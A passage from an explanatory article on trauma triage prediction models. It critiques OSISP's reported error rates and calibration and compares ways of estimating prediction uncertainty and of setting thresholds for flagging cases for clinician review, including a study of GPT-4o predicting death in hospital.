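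The other inputs are coarse. OSISP records age only as up to 55 or over 55 and puts every systolic blood pressure above 89 in one group. It can't distinguish the woman in the kitchen from a woman of 56, or her blood pressure of 135 from one of 95, although the American guideline treats anything below 110 as high-risk at her age. It also doesn't use her pulse, oxygen level or anticoagulant.

### OSISP alone and with current practice

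On its own, OSISP had 5.0% under-triage and 61.0% over-triage in Norway. Bakidou and colleagues (2026) used the Norwegian results to choose the cut-off that gave 5.0%, so that figure was not a test result in the usual sense. An ambulance service would have to set its cut-off before knowing its patients' outcomes.

If 31 in 1,000 patients were severely injured, as in England, and the error rates stayed the same, about 620 of every 1,000 patients would go to a trauma centre. The real number might be lower because a quarter of the Norwegian patients were severely injured, and the registry contains relatively few of the minor cases that are probably easiest to rule out.

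The study reported 2.7% under-triage and 19.7% over-triage for "complementary use", which means using OSISP together with current triage. Both rates are better than the American targets.

These figures come from an unusual calculation. The researchers started with the patients whom current practice had sent to the wrong kind of hospital. They then removed everyone whom OSISP classified correctly, which left only the patients whom both got wrong. If the two sets of errors were unrelated, the remaining shares would be the products of the error rates:

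Under-triage = 56.0% × 5.0% = 2.8%

Over-triage = 30.6% × 61.0% = 18.7%

The reported figures are very close to these.

No crew could follow this method. When OSISP and current practice disagree, the calculation uses whichever was right, and only the later injury score reveals which one that was. The published rates also give the results of two rules that crews could follow:

| Rule | Under-triage | Over-triage |
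|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 56.0% | 30.6% |
| OSISP alone | 5.0% | 61.0% |
| Trauma centre if either favours it | 2.7% | 71.9% |
| Trauma centre only if both favour it | 58.3% | 19.7% |
| Reported "complementary use" | 2.7% | 19.7% |

Over-triage under the "either" rule is 30.6% + 61.0% − 19.7% = 71.9%, because adding the first two figures double-counts the patients whom both would send. The reported result combines the under-triage of the "either" rule with the over-triage of the "both" rule, and no single rule in the table achieves both rates.

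Reviewers could in principle settle the disagreements between OSISP and the actual destination, but the study's patient counts imply that there were about 15,750 among 29,709 patients, or 53%. In about 13,170 of these cases, OSISP favoured a trauma centre and the patient had gone elsewhere. Roughly 4,000 of those patients were severely injured and 9,170 were not. To reach the reported figures, reviewers would have to separate these two groups without error and do the same for the other 2,580 disagreements. Disagreement might still be a useful reason for review, but at this cut-off it would flag more than half of all patients.

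The estimate that OSISP could reduce mortality from 4.1% to 3.4% is based on the 4,001 severely injured patients whom it would have redirected to a trauma centre, 447 of whom died. The researchers assumed that half of those deaths would have been prevented, because an earlier Norwegian study had found about twice the odds of survival among severely injured patients taken directly to trauma centres. The "either" rule would redirect all 4,001 but also the 9,170 others, so the estimated reduction in mortality would come with 72% over-triage, not 19.7%. The estimate also assumes that every patient could have reached a trauma centre in time, and that treatment there explains the whole difference in survival.

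The comparison with current practice has another weakness. Both registries record which hospital the patient reached, but not the crew's triage decision. A crew may have recognised a severe injury and still chosen a nearer hospital, so these data can't show whether OSISP judges severity better than crews do.

### What a calibration slope of 0.79 means

The Norwegian test also gave a calibration slope of 0.79. A slope of 1 means that the predictions are spread out by the right amount. Below 1, they are too extreme, so low risks are too low and high risks are too high. The relationship is a straight line in log-odds:

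log-odds of actual risk = intercept + slope × log-odds of predicted risk

With the intercept set to zero, a predicted risk of 5% works out like this:

1. The log-odds of 5% are −2.94.
2. Multiplying by 0.79 gives −2.33.
3. Converting back gives an actual risk of 8.9%.

A stated risk of 5% therefore corresponds to an actual risk of about 9%. The same calculation turns 1% into 2.6%, 20% into 25% and 80% into 75%, and leaves 50% unchanged. The study reports an intercept of −0.09, which would lower the 9% to about 8%. The Dutch model's slope of 0.952 turns 5% into only 5.7%.

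OSISP's error at low predicted risks is more dangerous than its error at high ones, because it can change where a patient is sent. Bakidou and colleagues mainly discuss the error at predicted risks above 60%, where OSISP's estimates are too high, and suggest that it may help prevent under-triage. But those patients would go to a trauma centre at any sensible cut-off, even without the overestimate.

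Under the five-to-one ratio, the cut-off is a risk of about 17%. With a slope of 0.79, a patient whose actual risk is 17% has a predicted risk of only 11.5%. Everyone with a predicted risk between 11.5% and 17% would go to the local hospital, although their actual risk is high enough to justify the trauma centre.

Developers can correct this by fitting a new slope and intercept to local patients whose outcomes they know. Refitting can't improve the area under the curve, because the patients stay ranked in the same order. Bakidou and colleagues describe a test of an older Dutch model in south-west England, in which the predicted number of severe injuries was wrong by a factor of about 2.5. Recalibration corrected the total, but the area under the curve stayed at 0.75.

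To recalibrate OSISP, the local data would also need to include the injury locations that crews recorded at the scene. If hospital codes were used instead, the probabilities would be accurate only for someone who already had the hospital's findings.

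## Attach an uncertainty estimate to each prediction

The woman in the kitchen and the young man with the rare bone disease both have a predicted risk of 20%, but the prediction for him is much less certain. To flag uncertain predictions, a system needs a measure of how uncertain each one is. Developers mainly use recalibrated probabilities, disagreement among many models, Dirichlet networks or conformal prediction. These methods differ in how much computation they need, and some can't show that his prediction is less certain than hers.

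### Recalibrated probabilities

The simplest measure of uncertainty is the predicted probability itself. If the probabilities are accurate, a patient with a 1% risk is a clear case and a patient with a 45% risk is not. Developers can recalibrate inaccurate probabilities.

Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification*, describe temperature scaling, the usual correction for neural networks. This method divides the network's raw outputs by a number, T, which developers fit using data from patients held out of training. With two possible outcomes, dividing the outputs by T also divides the log-odds of the predicted risk by T, so OSISP's calibration slope of 0.79 corresponds to a T of about 1.27.

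The correction takes almost no computing, but it needs local patients with known outcomes and works less well once new patients differ from them. It also leaves the woman and the young man with the same predicted risk, so it can't show that his prediction is less certain.

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. If 40 in 1,000 patients are severely injured, a model that gives everyone a 4% risk is calibrated, but its predictions don't help choose which patients to flag. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki saw something similar in a network whose training had gone wrong. It gave every label about the same probability and did no better than chance, yet it scored well on the standard measure of calibration error.

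### Disagreement among many models

Two models trained on the same data can predict different risks for the same patient. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki trained 100 image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. The probability of the correct label varied widely between classifiers for a difficult picture of a car, but much less for an easier picture of a deer.

Developers can turn this variation into an uncertainty estimate:

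1. Draw a random sample of the training patients and train a model on it.
2. Repeat this with new samples to build up a group of models.
3. Run every model on the new patient.
4. Use the average as the patient's risk and the spread as its uncertainty.

Suppose five models give the woman risks of 18%, 19%, 20%, 21% and 22%, and give the young man 3%, 7%, 12%, 23% and 55%. Both averages are 20%. For a yes-or-no outcome, the total variance is the average risk times one minus the average risk, which is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for both patients. It splits into two parts:

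total variance = average of risk × (1 − risk) + variance between the models' risks

This is 0.1598 + 0.0002 for the woman and 0.1249 + 0.0351 for the man. The second term, disagreement between models, makes up about 0.1% of her uncertainty and 22% of his, so this method does separate the two patients.

Developers have to train, store and run every model in the group. This takes modest resources for boosted trees but substantial resources for large neural networks. The method also fails when all the models share the same flaw. OSISP has no input for anticoagulants, so a hundred retrained copies of it could produce similar predictions for the woman without any of them accounting for the drug that makes her fall more dangerous.

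Bayesian averaging over decision trees is a more formal version. The software starts with one tree and proposes a small random change, such as adding, removing or altering a question. It then accepts or rejects the change based on how well the new tree fits the data and how plausible such a tree seemed beforehand. After thousands of steps, it has a large collection of trees, with better-supported trees appearing more often. Their predictions for a patient form a distribution, and the width of that distribution is the uncertainty estimate.

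Trauma researchers have worked for many years on estimating the uncertainty of predictions. Jakaite applied Bayesian methods to the risk of death from injury in *Feature Selection for Bayesian Evaluation of Trauma Death Risk* (2008). *Bayesian averaging over Decision Tree models for trauma severity scoring* (2017) tested averaging over decision trees on a large set of patients from the US National Trauma Data Bank. This method predicted survival more accurately than the standard one, a logistic regression that hospitals use to audit their care.

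The method's weakness is that its trees tend to grow too large. *The Bayesian Decision Tree Technique with a Sweeping Strategy* explains that without good prior knowledge of what a sensible tree looks like, most of the sample can come from trees that fit quirks of the training data. *Adaptive Bayesian learning for making risk-aware decisions* (2023) found that such trees divide trauma patients into unreasonably small groups, which makes the uncertainty estimate unreliable. Its new sampling strategy produced smaller trees and less uncertain predictions of survival. But lower uncertainty is an improvement only if the predictions are right, because a falsely confident model would also have low uncertainty. Both trauma studies predicted survival, whereas a triage system has to find severely injured patients, most of whom survive.

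### Dirichlet networks

A Dirichlet network is a neural network that outputs an amount of evidence for each label, from zero upwards. The evidence works like a count of similar past patients, although nobody has counted any. Three formulas turn it into a risk and an uncertainty:

parameter for a label = evidence for that label + 1

probability of a label = its parameter ÷ sum of all parameters

uncertainty = number of labels ÷ sum of all parameters

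With invented evidence for the two patients, and for a third about whom the network has no evidence at all, the results are:

| | Evidence for severe | Evidence for not severe | Parameters | Risk | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in the kitchen | 39 | 159 | 40 and 160 | 20% | 2 ÷ 200 = 0.01 |
| Young man | 1 | 7 | 2 and 8 | 20% | 2 ÷ 10 = 0.20 |
| No evidence | 0 | 0 | 1 and 1 | 50% | 2 ÷ 2 = 1 |

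The last row is odd for trauma, where about 3% of patients are severely injured. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) explains that adding 1 to each label assumes in advance that all labels are equally likely. Developers can use the real proportions instead.

The method is fast because a single run of one network gives both numbers, but developers would have to replace a boosted-tree classifier with a neural network. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki also found that the results depend heavily on technical choices, such as how strongly training penalises excess evidence. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports that a network gets no training signal from cases for which it outputs zero evidence, so it can't learn from the examples it handles worst. The study proposes a change to the training that restores the signal.

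### Confidence scores for gunshot wounds

The main trauma example is the Field Artificial Intelligence Triage model, a Dirichlet network for patients shot in the trunk or where a limb joins it. *Development of a field artificial intelligence triage tool* (2021) trained it on 29,816 American patients aged 16 to 60, using information available in the field. The area under the curve was 0.89 for shock, 0.86 for early massive transfusion and 0.82 for major surgery. A second model estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely each prediction was to be right:

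| Outcome | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shock | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Massive transfusion | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| Major surgery | 0.69 | 0.24 |

These gaps are large, and they suggest that the scores carry real information about errors. But a service needs to know how many errors it would catch if it flagged every prediction below some cut-off, and averages can't answer that. Here are two invented sets of 1,000 predictions with the same means as for shock:

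| | Scores all alike | Scores spread out |
|---|---|---|
| 100 wrong predictions, mean 0.25 | All at 0.25 | 75 at 0.03 and 25 at 0.91 |
| 900 right predictions, mean 0.87 | All at 0.87 | 720 at 1.00 and 180 at 0.35 |
| Flagged at a cut-off of 0.5 | 100 | 255 |
| Errors caught | 100 | 75 |

In the second set, reviewers get two and a half times as many cases and still never see a quarter of the errors.

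*Artificial Intelligence for Decision Emulation (Medic-AIDE)* (Tsiligkaridis, 2019), an earlier report on the same technique, compared five neural networks at detecting an irregular heartbeat. One rival Dirichlet method had a slightly higher median uncertainty on its errors than another (65% of the maximum possible versus 59.5%), but flagging every prediction above 90% of the maximum would have caught only 3% of its errors, versus 37% of the other's. Tsiligkaridis's own method, the forerunner of the gunshot model, did best. Its median error had the maximum uncertainty, but the same cut-off would have caught only 69% of its errors. The test set was small, with perhaps 30 errors for each method.

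The averages also combine missed cases with false alarms. In the same report, Tsiligkaridis tested the earlier model on 24,428 gunshot patients, 11% of whom were in shock. It missed 15.6% of the patients in shock and raised a false alarm for 21.9% of the others, or about 17 misses and 195 false alarms per 1,000 patients. The average confidence of these wrong predictions would mostly reflect the false alarms, so it would change little even if all 17 misses had high confidence.

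The confidence score is also hard to read as a literal probability. With only two possible answers, a prediction with a 25% chance of being right should be reversed, because the opposite answer would be right 75% of the time. It makes more sense to use the score to rank predictions.

Alser, Dorken-Gallastegi and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Field Artificial Intelligence Triage (FAIT) tool*, extended the work to predicting intensive care admission (39,916 patients, area under the curve 0.85) and mechanical ventilation (39,591 patients, 0.87). They judged the model by this area and a related measure of accuracy, neither of which tests whether a confidence score can identify wrong predictions. The patients had gunshot wounds and a median age of 27, so the results are also weak evidence for how the model would perform on older people who fall at home.

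### The case against Dirichlet uncertainty

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, argue that the uncertainty from most Dirichlet networks has no statistical meaning. Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as a model learns from more patients. They proved that several common training methods instead push the network towards a fixed target, which for the usual choice of loss is:

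parameter for a label = 1 + true probability of that label ÷ penalty weight

The penalty weight is a setting that developers choose before training. For a patient with a true risk of 20%, two ordinary settings give very different answers:

| Penalty weight | Parameters | Risk | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 and 9 | 25% | 0.17 |
| 0.01 | 21 and 81 | 21% | 0.02 |

The formula doesn't include the number of training patients, so the uncertainty would stay the same however much data the developers collected. If training reached the target exactly, the woman and the young man would also get the same uncertainty, because the parameters add up to the same total for every patient. When Shen and colleagues trained such networks on growing sets of images, accuracy rose but the epistemic uncertainty barely changed.

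Real networks never fit the target perfectly, and they often produce less evidence for inputs unlike their training data. Shen and colleagues therefore describe them as detectors of unfamiliar cases, which could still be useful for triage. They also ran a test similar to flagging, using the uncertainty estimates to pick out wrong predictions on two image datasets. The best results came from training a group of models and then training one Dirichlet network to imitate the group. The final network is still fast, but developers must also train every model in the group.

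Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) independently reached a similar conclusion in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* In emergency triage, Qiang and colleagues cite Shen and colleagues' critique when they warn that this kind of uncertainty may not reliably identify wrong predictions.

Defenders of the method mostly accept the theoretical criticism. Liu and colleagues agree that the uncertainty doesn't fall to zero with unlimited data, but reinterpret it as the spread of plausible probabilities under one fixed model. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), a study of search behaviour, also accepts the proofs but adopts Meinert and colleagues' argument that the method is a useful heuristic. *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (Yoon and Kim, 2025) offers the most substantial answer. It replaces the Dirichlet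 distribution with a more flexible one and reports uncertainty that does fall as data increase, though it was tested on standard machine-learning datasets and not on patients.

The heuristic defence is reasonable for flagging, up to a point. A system can use a number with no statistical meaning if it ranks the errors first, and developers can check whether it does. The proof by Shen and colleagues also may not apply to the gunshot model, because its training method differs from the six they analysed. But nobody should tell a reviewer that an uncertainty of 0.01 means the model was trained on data from many similar patients.

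### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns the output of any classifier into a set of labels. In triage, the set can contain "severe", "not severe", both or neither. Developers choose an error rate in advance. On average, the set omits the true label no more often than that rate, as long as new patients resemble those used for calibration.

*Conformal Prediction in Clinical Medical Sciences* (Vazquez and Facelli, 2022) describes Mondrian conformal prediction, a version of conformal prediction that treats each label separately. Trauma systems need this version because severe injuries are rare. If 31 in 1,000 patients are severely injured, a system that always returned "not severe" would miss every severe injury but be wrong for only 3.1% of patients, which is within a 5% limit on overall error.

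Suppose developers have 99 severely injured calibration patients, whom they kept out of training, and accept a 5% error rate:

1. They give each of the 99 patients a score of one minus the predicted risk. A severely injured patient with a predicted risk of 3% scores 0.97, which marks a bad mistake by the model.
2. They sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. They calculate which score to use as the cut-off: (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95, so they take the 95th smallest.
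4. For a new patient, they keep the label "severe" if one minus the predicted risk is no higher than the cut-off.

If the 95th smallest score is 0.97, the system keeps "severe" for everyone with a predicted risk of at least 3%.

If a new severely injured patient resembles the other 99, they are equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are put in order. The system keeps "severe" in 95 of those places, so it has a 95% chance of keeping it for the new patient. This guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but the cut-off will then almost never rule anything out.

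Vazquez and Facelli give the same rule as a p-value, the share of patients, including the new one, whose scores are at least as high as the new patient's:

p-value for "severe" = (1 + number of severe calibration patients with a score at least as high) ÷ (number of severe calibration patients + 1)

The system drops the label if the p-value is 5% or less. With 19 severe patients in the calibration set, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 20, or exactly 5%. With 18 it is 1 in 19, or 5.3%, so the system can never rule out "severe", however minor the injury. At the English rate, developers would need about 600 patients to find 19 severe injuries, and about 3,200 to find 99. The 95% is also an average over many possible calibration sets. With only 99 severe patients, the true figure for any one set will typically differ from 95% by about two percentage points.

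### How a set becomes a flag

The developers repeat the calculation for patients without severe injuries, this time using the predicted risk itself as the score. With 3,099 of them, the cut-off is the 2,945th smallest score. If that score is 0.25, the system keeps "not severe" for everyone with a predicted risk of 25% or less. Together, the two cut-offs give:

| Predicted risk | Labels in the set | What the system does |
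|---|---|---|
| Below 3% | Not severe | Gives a low-risk answer |
| 3% to 25% | Both | Flags the prediction |
| Above 25% | Severe | Gives a high-risk answer |

*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses the same principle. The system accepts a prediction if the set has exactly one label and otherwise passes the case to a person. The woman's 20% falls in the middle band, so a clinician reviews her case.

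An empty set can arise when the cut-off for "severe" is higher than the cut-off for "not severe". For example, a better model or a higher allowed error rate might lead the system to keep "severe" only above 30% and "not severe" only below 10%. A patient with a 20% risk then gets neither label, so the system should flag this case too.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor*, show how the prediction set changes with the error rate. In their example, a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, has p-values of 0.37 for survival and 0.08 for death. At a 5% error rate the set contains both labels, at 15% it contains only survival, and at 40% it is empty. They suggest that an empty set typically means the patient differs from the training data. This interpretation can be misleading when the scores come from a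 single predicted risk, as they do here, because an ordinary patient's risk can fall between the cut-offs.

For the same reason, this version of conformal prediction can't separate the woman from the young man. They have the same risk, so they get the same set. Developers can use other scores that might produce a different set for him, such as one that compares how close a patient is to past patients with the same label and to those with the other label.

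### What the guarantee leaves out

A prediction set that contains both labels always includes the right one, so a system can meet its coverage target by often returning both. *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) reports coverage of about 90%, but 72.7% of its sets contained both labels. All the errors were therefore in the other 27.3%. If 10% of all sets were wrong, more than a third of the predictions that gave a definite answer were wrong.

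Yang and colleagues found a more useful balance in sepsis, using a boosted-tree model and a target error rate of 10%. In 4,187 patients from the hospital that supplied the training data, the system flagged 29.4% and made wrong predictions for 10.5%. Among unflagged patients, the error rate was 14.8%. In 10,362 patients from other hospitals, it flagged 38.6%, and 19.2% of the unflagged predictions were wrong. Yang and colleagues compare these results with error rates of 34.6% and 43.8% for the model without conformal prediction. But only about 17% of the patients died, so predicting survival for everyone would have produced fewer errors than that model.

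The label-by-label method does limit the share of severely injured patients whom the system confidently calls "not severe". At a 5% error rate and 31 severe injuries in 1,000 patients, the system would make this mistake for at most one or two patients on average. For a trauma service, this is probably the most valuable property of any of the four methods.

The limit applies to severely injured patients as a whole, not to every group of them. Rafe and Das (2026), in *CHOIR*, applied conformal prediction to 4.04 million Texas road crashes, using five levels of injury recorded by the police. With a single cut-off, every model reached 90% coverage overall, but coverage of motorcyclists or unrestrained drivers was 86.8% or lower. One boosted-tree model covered only 37.4% of unrestrained drivers. Calculating separate cut-offs for four groups of drivers brought coverage to about 90% in each, but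 the sets for high-risk drivers spanned an average of 3.6 to 4.6 of the five levels, which gives a user very little information. A trauma service could calculate a separate cut-off for patients over 80, but it would need enough severely injured patients in that age group to calibrate it.

Evidence from trauma patients is limited. *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values* (2023) used data from 28,855 patients in TraumaBase, a critical care trauma database, and achieved more than 90% coverage despite gaps in the records. However, it predicted platelet levels on arrival, not injury severity.

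A prediction set also gives a reviewer less information than a probability. Patients with risks of 4% and 24% both get the set "severe or not severe", although most clinicians would treat them differently. Hullman and colleagues point out that the best way to act on such a set is not well defined. The system should therefore show the reviewer the risk as well as the flag.

For a boosted-tree classifier like those in Sweden or the Netherlands, the methods work best together. Recalibration makes the predicted risk accurate, label-by-label conformal prediction limits confident misses, and a small group of retrained models can pick out patients like the young man. There is little reason to switch to a Dirichlet network unless computing time is very limited.

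### When the predictor is a language model

A language model can read a crew's free-text notes, which a boosted-tree model can't use directly. But it answers in words, and many commercial models don't give users the internal scores needed to calculate a probability, so developers have to estimate one from the answers.

Shah-Mohammadi, Millar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death*, tried this at the University of Utah with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The patients had acute kidney failure and had come to intensive care through the emergency department. The researchers gave GPT-4o all the notes from each patient's first 24 hours and asked it 30 times whether the patient was at high risk of dying in hospital, requesting a one-word answer, "Yes" or "No". Each time, they recorded the ten most likely words with their probabilities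 and added up the probabilities for "yes" and for "no". They used these totals in place of a classifier's risk in the conformal calculation.

GPT-4o's answer was "Yes" for almost every patient. It identified 93% of the patients who died but only 13% of those who survived. The question's wording may partly explain this, because a patient can be at high risk and still survive, but the study counted "Yes" as wrong for every survivor.

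The researchers used one cut-off for both outcomes, with a target coverage of 90%. Overall coverage was 90.4%, but it was 99.7% for patients who died and 81.1% for those who survived. Both labels appeared in 67.1% of all prediction sets. About 20 of every 100 survivors got a single label, and for 19 of those 20 it was "death". The test group contained equal numbers of deaths and survivals, but at the hospital's actual death rate of 19.3%, more than 60% of patients labelled only "death" would have survived.

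Shah-Mohammadi and colleagues suggest a separate cut-off for each outcome, which should even out the coverage. They also found that the model made confident mistakes, which separate cut-offs would not remove. Asking the model the same question 30 times measures how consistent its answers are, but it may misread a note the same way every time. Newer language models may well be more accurate than GPT-4o, but developers would still have to check whether a model's stated confidence falls when its answers are wrong.

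The length of the notes also mattered. Among patients who died, the notes averaged 1,376 tokens (roughly a thousand words) for those GPT-4o correctly identified and 461 tokens for those it missed. An ambulance record written in a few minutes is likely to be closer in length to the shorter notes.

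## Set the threshold for flagging

Each method of estimating uncertainty produces a number, and a service must decide which values should trigger a review. If it flags too few predictions, reviewers won't see most of the model's mistakes, but if it flags too many, they will spend their time on patients whose destination was already clear. The oldest rule for setting this threshold compares the burden of a review with the expected harm of acting without one.

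### The cost rule

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) restates a rule that Chow published in 1970. In its simplest form, the rule assigns a penalty of 1 to every wrong prediction and a smaller penalty, c, to every flagged case. The model should make a prediction only if its chance of being right is above 1 − c. If c is 0.2, it predicts "severe" when the risk of severe injury is above 80% and "not severe" when the risk is below 20%, and flags everyone in between.

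In triage, a miss costs more than a false alarm. For a patient with risk p, the expected costs are:

| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Local hospital | p × cost of a miss |
| Trauma centre | (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm |
| Ask a reviewer who is always right | cost of a review |

The system should flag the patient when the review is the cheapest of the three, which happens between two limits:

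lower limit = cost of a review ÷ cost of a miss

upper limit = 1 − (cost of a review ÷ cost of a false alarm)

Suppose a false alarm carries a penalty of 1, a miss 10 (twice the ratio in the earlier examples) and a review 0.5. The flagged band then runs from 5% to 50%. Without reviewers, the single cut-off would be 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%.

That cut-off divides the band into two groups. Reviews can prevent misses in the lower group, from 5% to 9%, but only unnecessary journeys in the upper group, from 9% to 50%. The woman in the kitchen, with a risk of 20%, is in the upper group. Her expected loss is 2 at the local hospital, 0.8 at the trauma centre and 0.5 with a review.

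The group below the cut-off can include many patients who go on to have critical outcomes. *Development and internal validation of triage-stage prediction models for short-term critical outcomes* tested a cut-off of 10.6% on 553 emergency patients entering observation or hospital care. The cut-off missed 22 of the 64 patients who had a critical outcome. The 406 patients below it had an average risk of 5.4%, so at the costs above, many would have been worth reviewing.

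Doctors have a similar rule for diagnostic tests. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) calculates two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test only between them.

### When reviewers make mistakes

A real reviewer is sometimes wrong, which adds to the expected cost of a review. Singh and colleagues include this in their cost formula. With separate rates for the two kinds of mistake, it becomes:

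cost of asking = cost of a review + (reviewer's miss rate × p × cost of a miss) + (reviewer's false alarm rate × (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm)

*The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* handles an imperfect laboratory test in the same way, using the test's sensitivity and specificity.

With costs of 10, 1 and 0.5, the flagged band shrinks quickly as reviewers get worse:

| Reviewer's miss rate | Reviewer's false alarm rate | Flagged band |
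|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5% to 50% |
| 10% | 10% | 6.6% to 21% |
| 15% | 15% | 7.5% to 15% |
| 26% | 15% | 8.6% to 10% |
| 25% | 25% | None |

If a reviewer makes each mistake 15% of the time, asking about the woman in the kitchen is no longer worthwhile. The expected loss from asking is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.12 = 0.92, compared with 0.8 for driving her straight to the trauma centre. The fourth row adds the 11-point rise in misses that Jabbour and colleagues found when clinicians saw a deferral message. If trauma reviewers reacted in the same way, almost no patients would be worth flagging.

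If the two error rates are equal, the band disappears when both reach about 22%. In tests by Singh and colleagues, flagging saved money only if reviewers were wrong less than 18% of the time.

These calculations assume that reviewers are equally accurate at every level of risk. They also treat the woman and the young man with the rare bone disease alike, because both have a predicted risk of 20%. If reviewers are much better than the model at judging patients like him, the band should be wider for those patients. To find out, a service would need to measure its reviewers' error rates on both kinds of patient.

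### Inaccurate probabilities and unknown costs

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects to Chow's rule on the grounds that nobody has exact probabilities in practice and the costs are usually unknown.

The first objection matters for OSISP because its predicted risk of 5% corresponds to an actual risk of almost 9%. If a service flagged only patients with a predicted risk above 5%, it would leave out nearly everyone with an actual risk between 5% and 9%, the group in which reviews can prevent misses.

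Recalibration is one remedy. Another is to find the limits by trial:

1. Take local patients with known outcomes.
2. Try many pairs of limits on them.
3. Add up the cost of the misses, false alarms and reviews for each pair.
4. Keep the pair with the lowest total, and test it on other patients.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) reports that when the probabilities contain errors, a separate threshold for each label gives a better trade-off than Chow's rule.

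Limits found in this way can also produce fewer false alarms than conformal prediction. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026) compared several methods of checking whether face photographs meet the standard for travel documents. Label-by-label conformal prediction led to a request for a new photograph in 10.4% of cases and had a false positive rate of 3.9%. For a tuned rule with unequal limits, the figures were 7.3% and 1.5%. But this comparison is about false alarms, and the main reason to use conformal prediction for triage is that it limits confident misses.

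The two methods also serve different purposes. In the earlier conformal example, the limits of 3% and 25% depended on the error rate the developers chose, not on the consequences of a miss, a false alarm or a review. A service could use the conformal limits to cap confident misses and then check whether the resulting reviews are worthwhile.

Uncertainty about the penalties is harder to resolve. If the penalty for a review is 0.5, the lower limit is 10% when the penalty for a miss is 5, 5% when it is 10, and 1% when it is 50. In the first invented example of 1,000 patients, 700 had a predicted risk of 1%, 200 had 5%, 80 had 20% and 20 had 60%. Moving the lower limit from just under 5% to just under 1% would raise the number of flagged patients from 280 to 980. People who disagree about how bad a miss is will therefore disagree about whether to review about a quarter of patients or nearly all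 of them. In practice, the number of available reviewers may determine the limit.

### Error against answered share

Developers can show the effect of every threshold on one curve. They let the model answer only for the 10% of patients it is most confident about, then 20%, and so on up to everyone. At each step, they plot the share of patients the model answers for against the error among those patients. Most papers call this a risk–coverage curve, where "coverage" is that share.

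The table extends the earlier example, in which the model missed 17 of 170 severe injuries among 1,000 patients. It counts only misses, and the new rows are also invented.

| Answered share | Severe injuries missed | Misses per 1,000 answered | Misses per 1,000 patients in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| 90% | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| 80% | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 50% | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 20% | 2 | 10 | 2 |

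The top row is the model without flags. Random flagging would leave about 17 misses per 1,000 answered patients in every row, so a flat curve means the flags are no better than random. The first 200 flags remove 12 misses from the model's answers, but the next 300 remove only two. Suppose reviewers are perfect, and the service gives a miss a weight of 10 and a review a weight of 0.5. The first 200 reviews then total 100 and prevent misses totalling 120, while the next 300 total 150 and prevent misses totalling 20. Unless those extra reviews also prevented many unnecessary journeys, the service should stop adding flags when the model still answers about 80% of patients.

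In the last row, the error among answered patients goes up even though the model answers fewer of them, because two of the misses have very high confidence and make up a larger share of a smaller group. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, explain when to use each of the two right-hand columns. Misses per 1,000 answered is the right figure for someone who wants to know how likely an unflagged prediction is to be wrong. Misses per 1,000 patients in all is better for comparing methods across all thresholds.

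Many papers instead summarise the curve by the area under it, using the error among answered patients. Traub and colleagues show that this area gives too much weight to the few mistakes with the highest confidence. They compared 13 ways of scoring confidence on six datasets, and switching to the error among all patients substantially changed the rankings on five. An ambulance service can more simply compare methods at the answered share it can manage.

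### "I don't know" in the emergency department

Four recent studies test flagging thresholds on past records. None is specific to trauma, and none had clinicians review the flagged cases.

Abdulai, Storm and Ehrlich (2025), in *I don't know*, used records of 560,486 adult visits to the emergency departments of three hospitals. They trained boosted trees to predict each patient's disposition, meaning where the patient goes after the emergency department, and used conformal prediction to add a "Don't know" answer. They then tested the model on 56,000 visits:

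| Confidence setting | "Don't know" | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flagging | 0% | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| 60% | 4.9% | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| 90% | 34.5% | 0.88 | 0.99 |

The sensitivity of 0.88, up from 0.72, almost certainly excludes the flagged patients. Counting "Don't know" as a positive prediction would have lowered specificity, and counting it as a negative one would have lowered sensitivity. Instead both rose, as happens when difficult cases are excluded.

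The result is still useful. Without flags, the model missed 28% of the patients it should have identified. At the 90% setting, it missed 12% of such patients among the visits it did not flag, so its unflagged misses were at most 12% of all such patients. But reviewers would have to assess more than a third of all visits, and the sensitivity of the whole system would depend on how well they identified these patients. The outcome the model predicts is also a decision by hospital staff, which may reflect local habits or the number of free beds as well as the patient's condition.

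### Disagreeing with the triage nurse

Qiang and colleagues compared several flagging rules on the same emergency department predictions. Their model, CRS-Triage, reads the vital signs and the text about the patient's complaint separately. Its confidence score falls when readings are missing, when the text is short or vague, or when the two sources suggest different levels of urgency. This could help with the woman in the kitchen if her vital signs were normal but the text recorded that she kept repeating herself.

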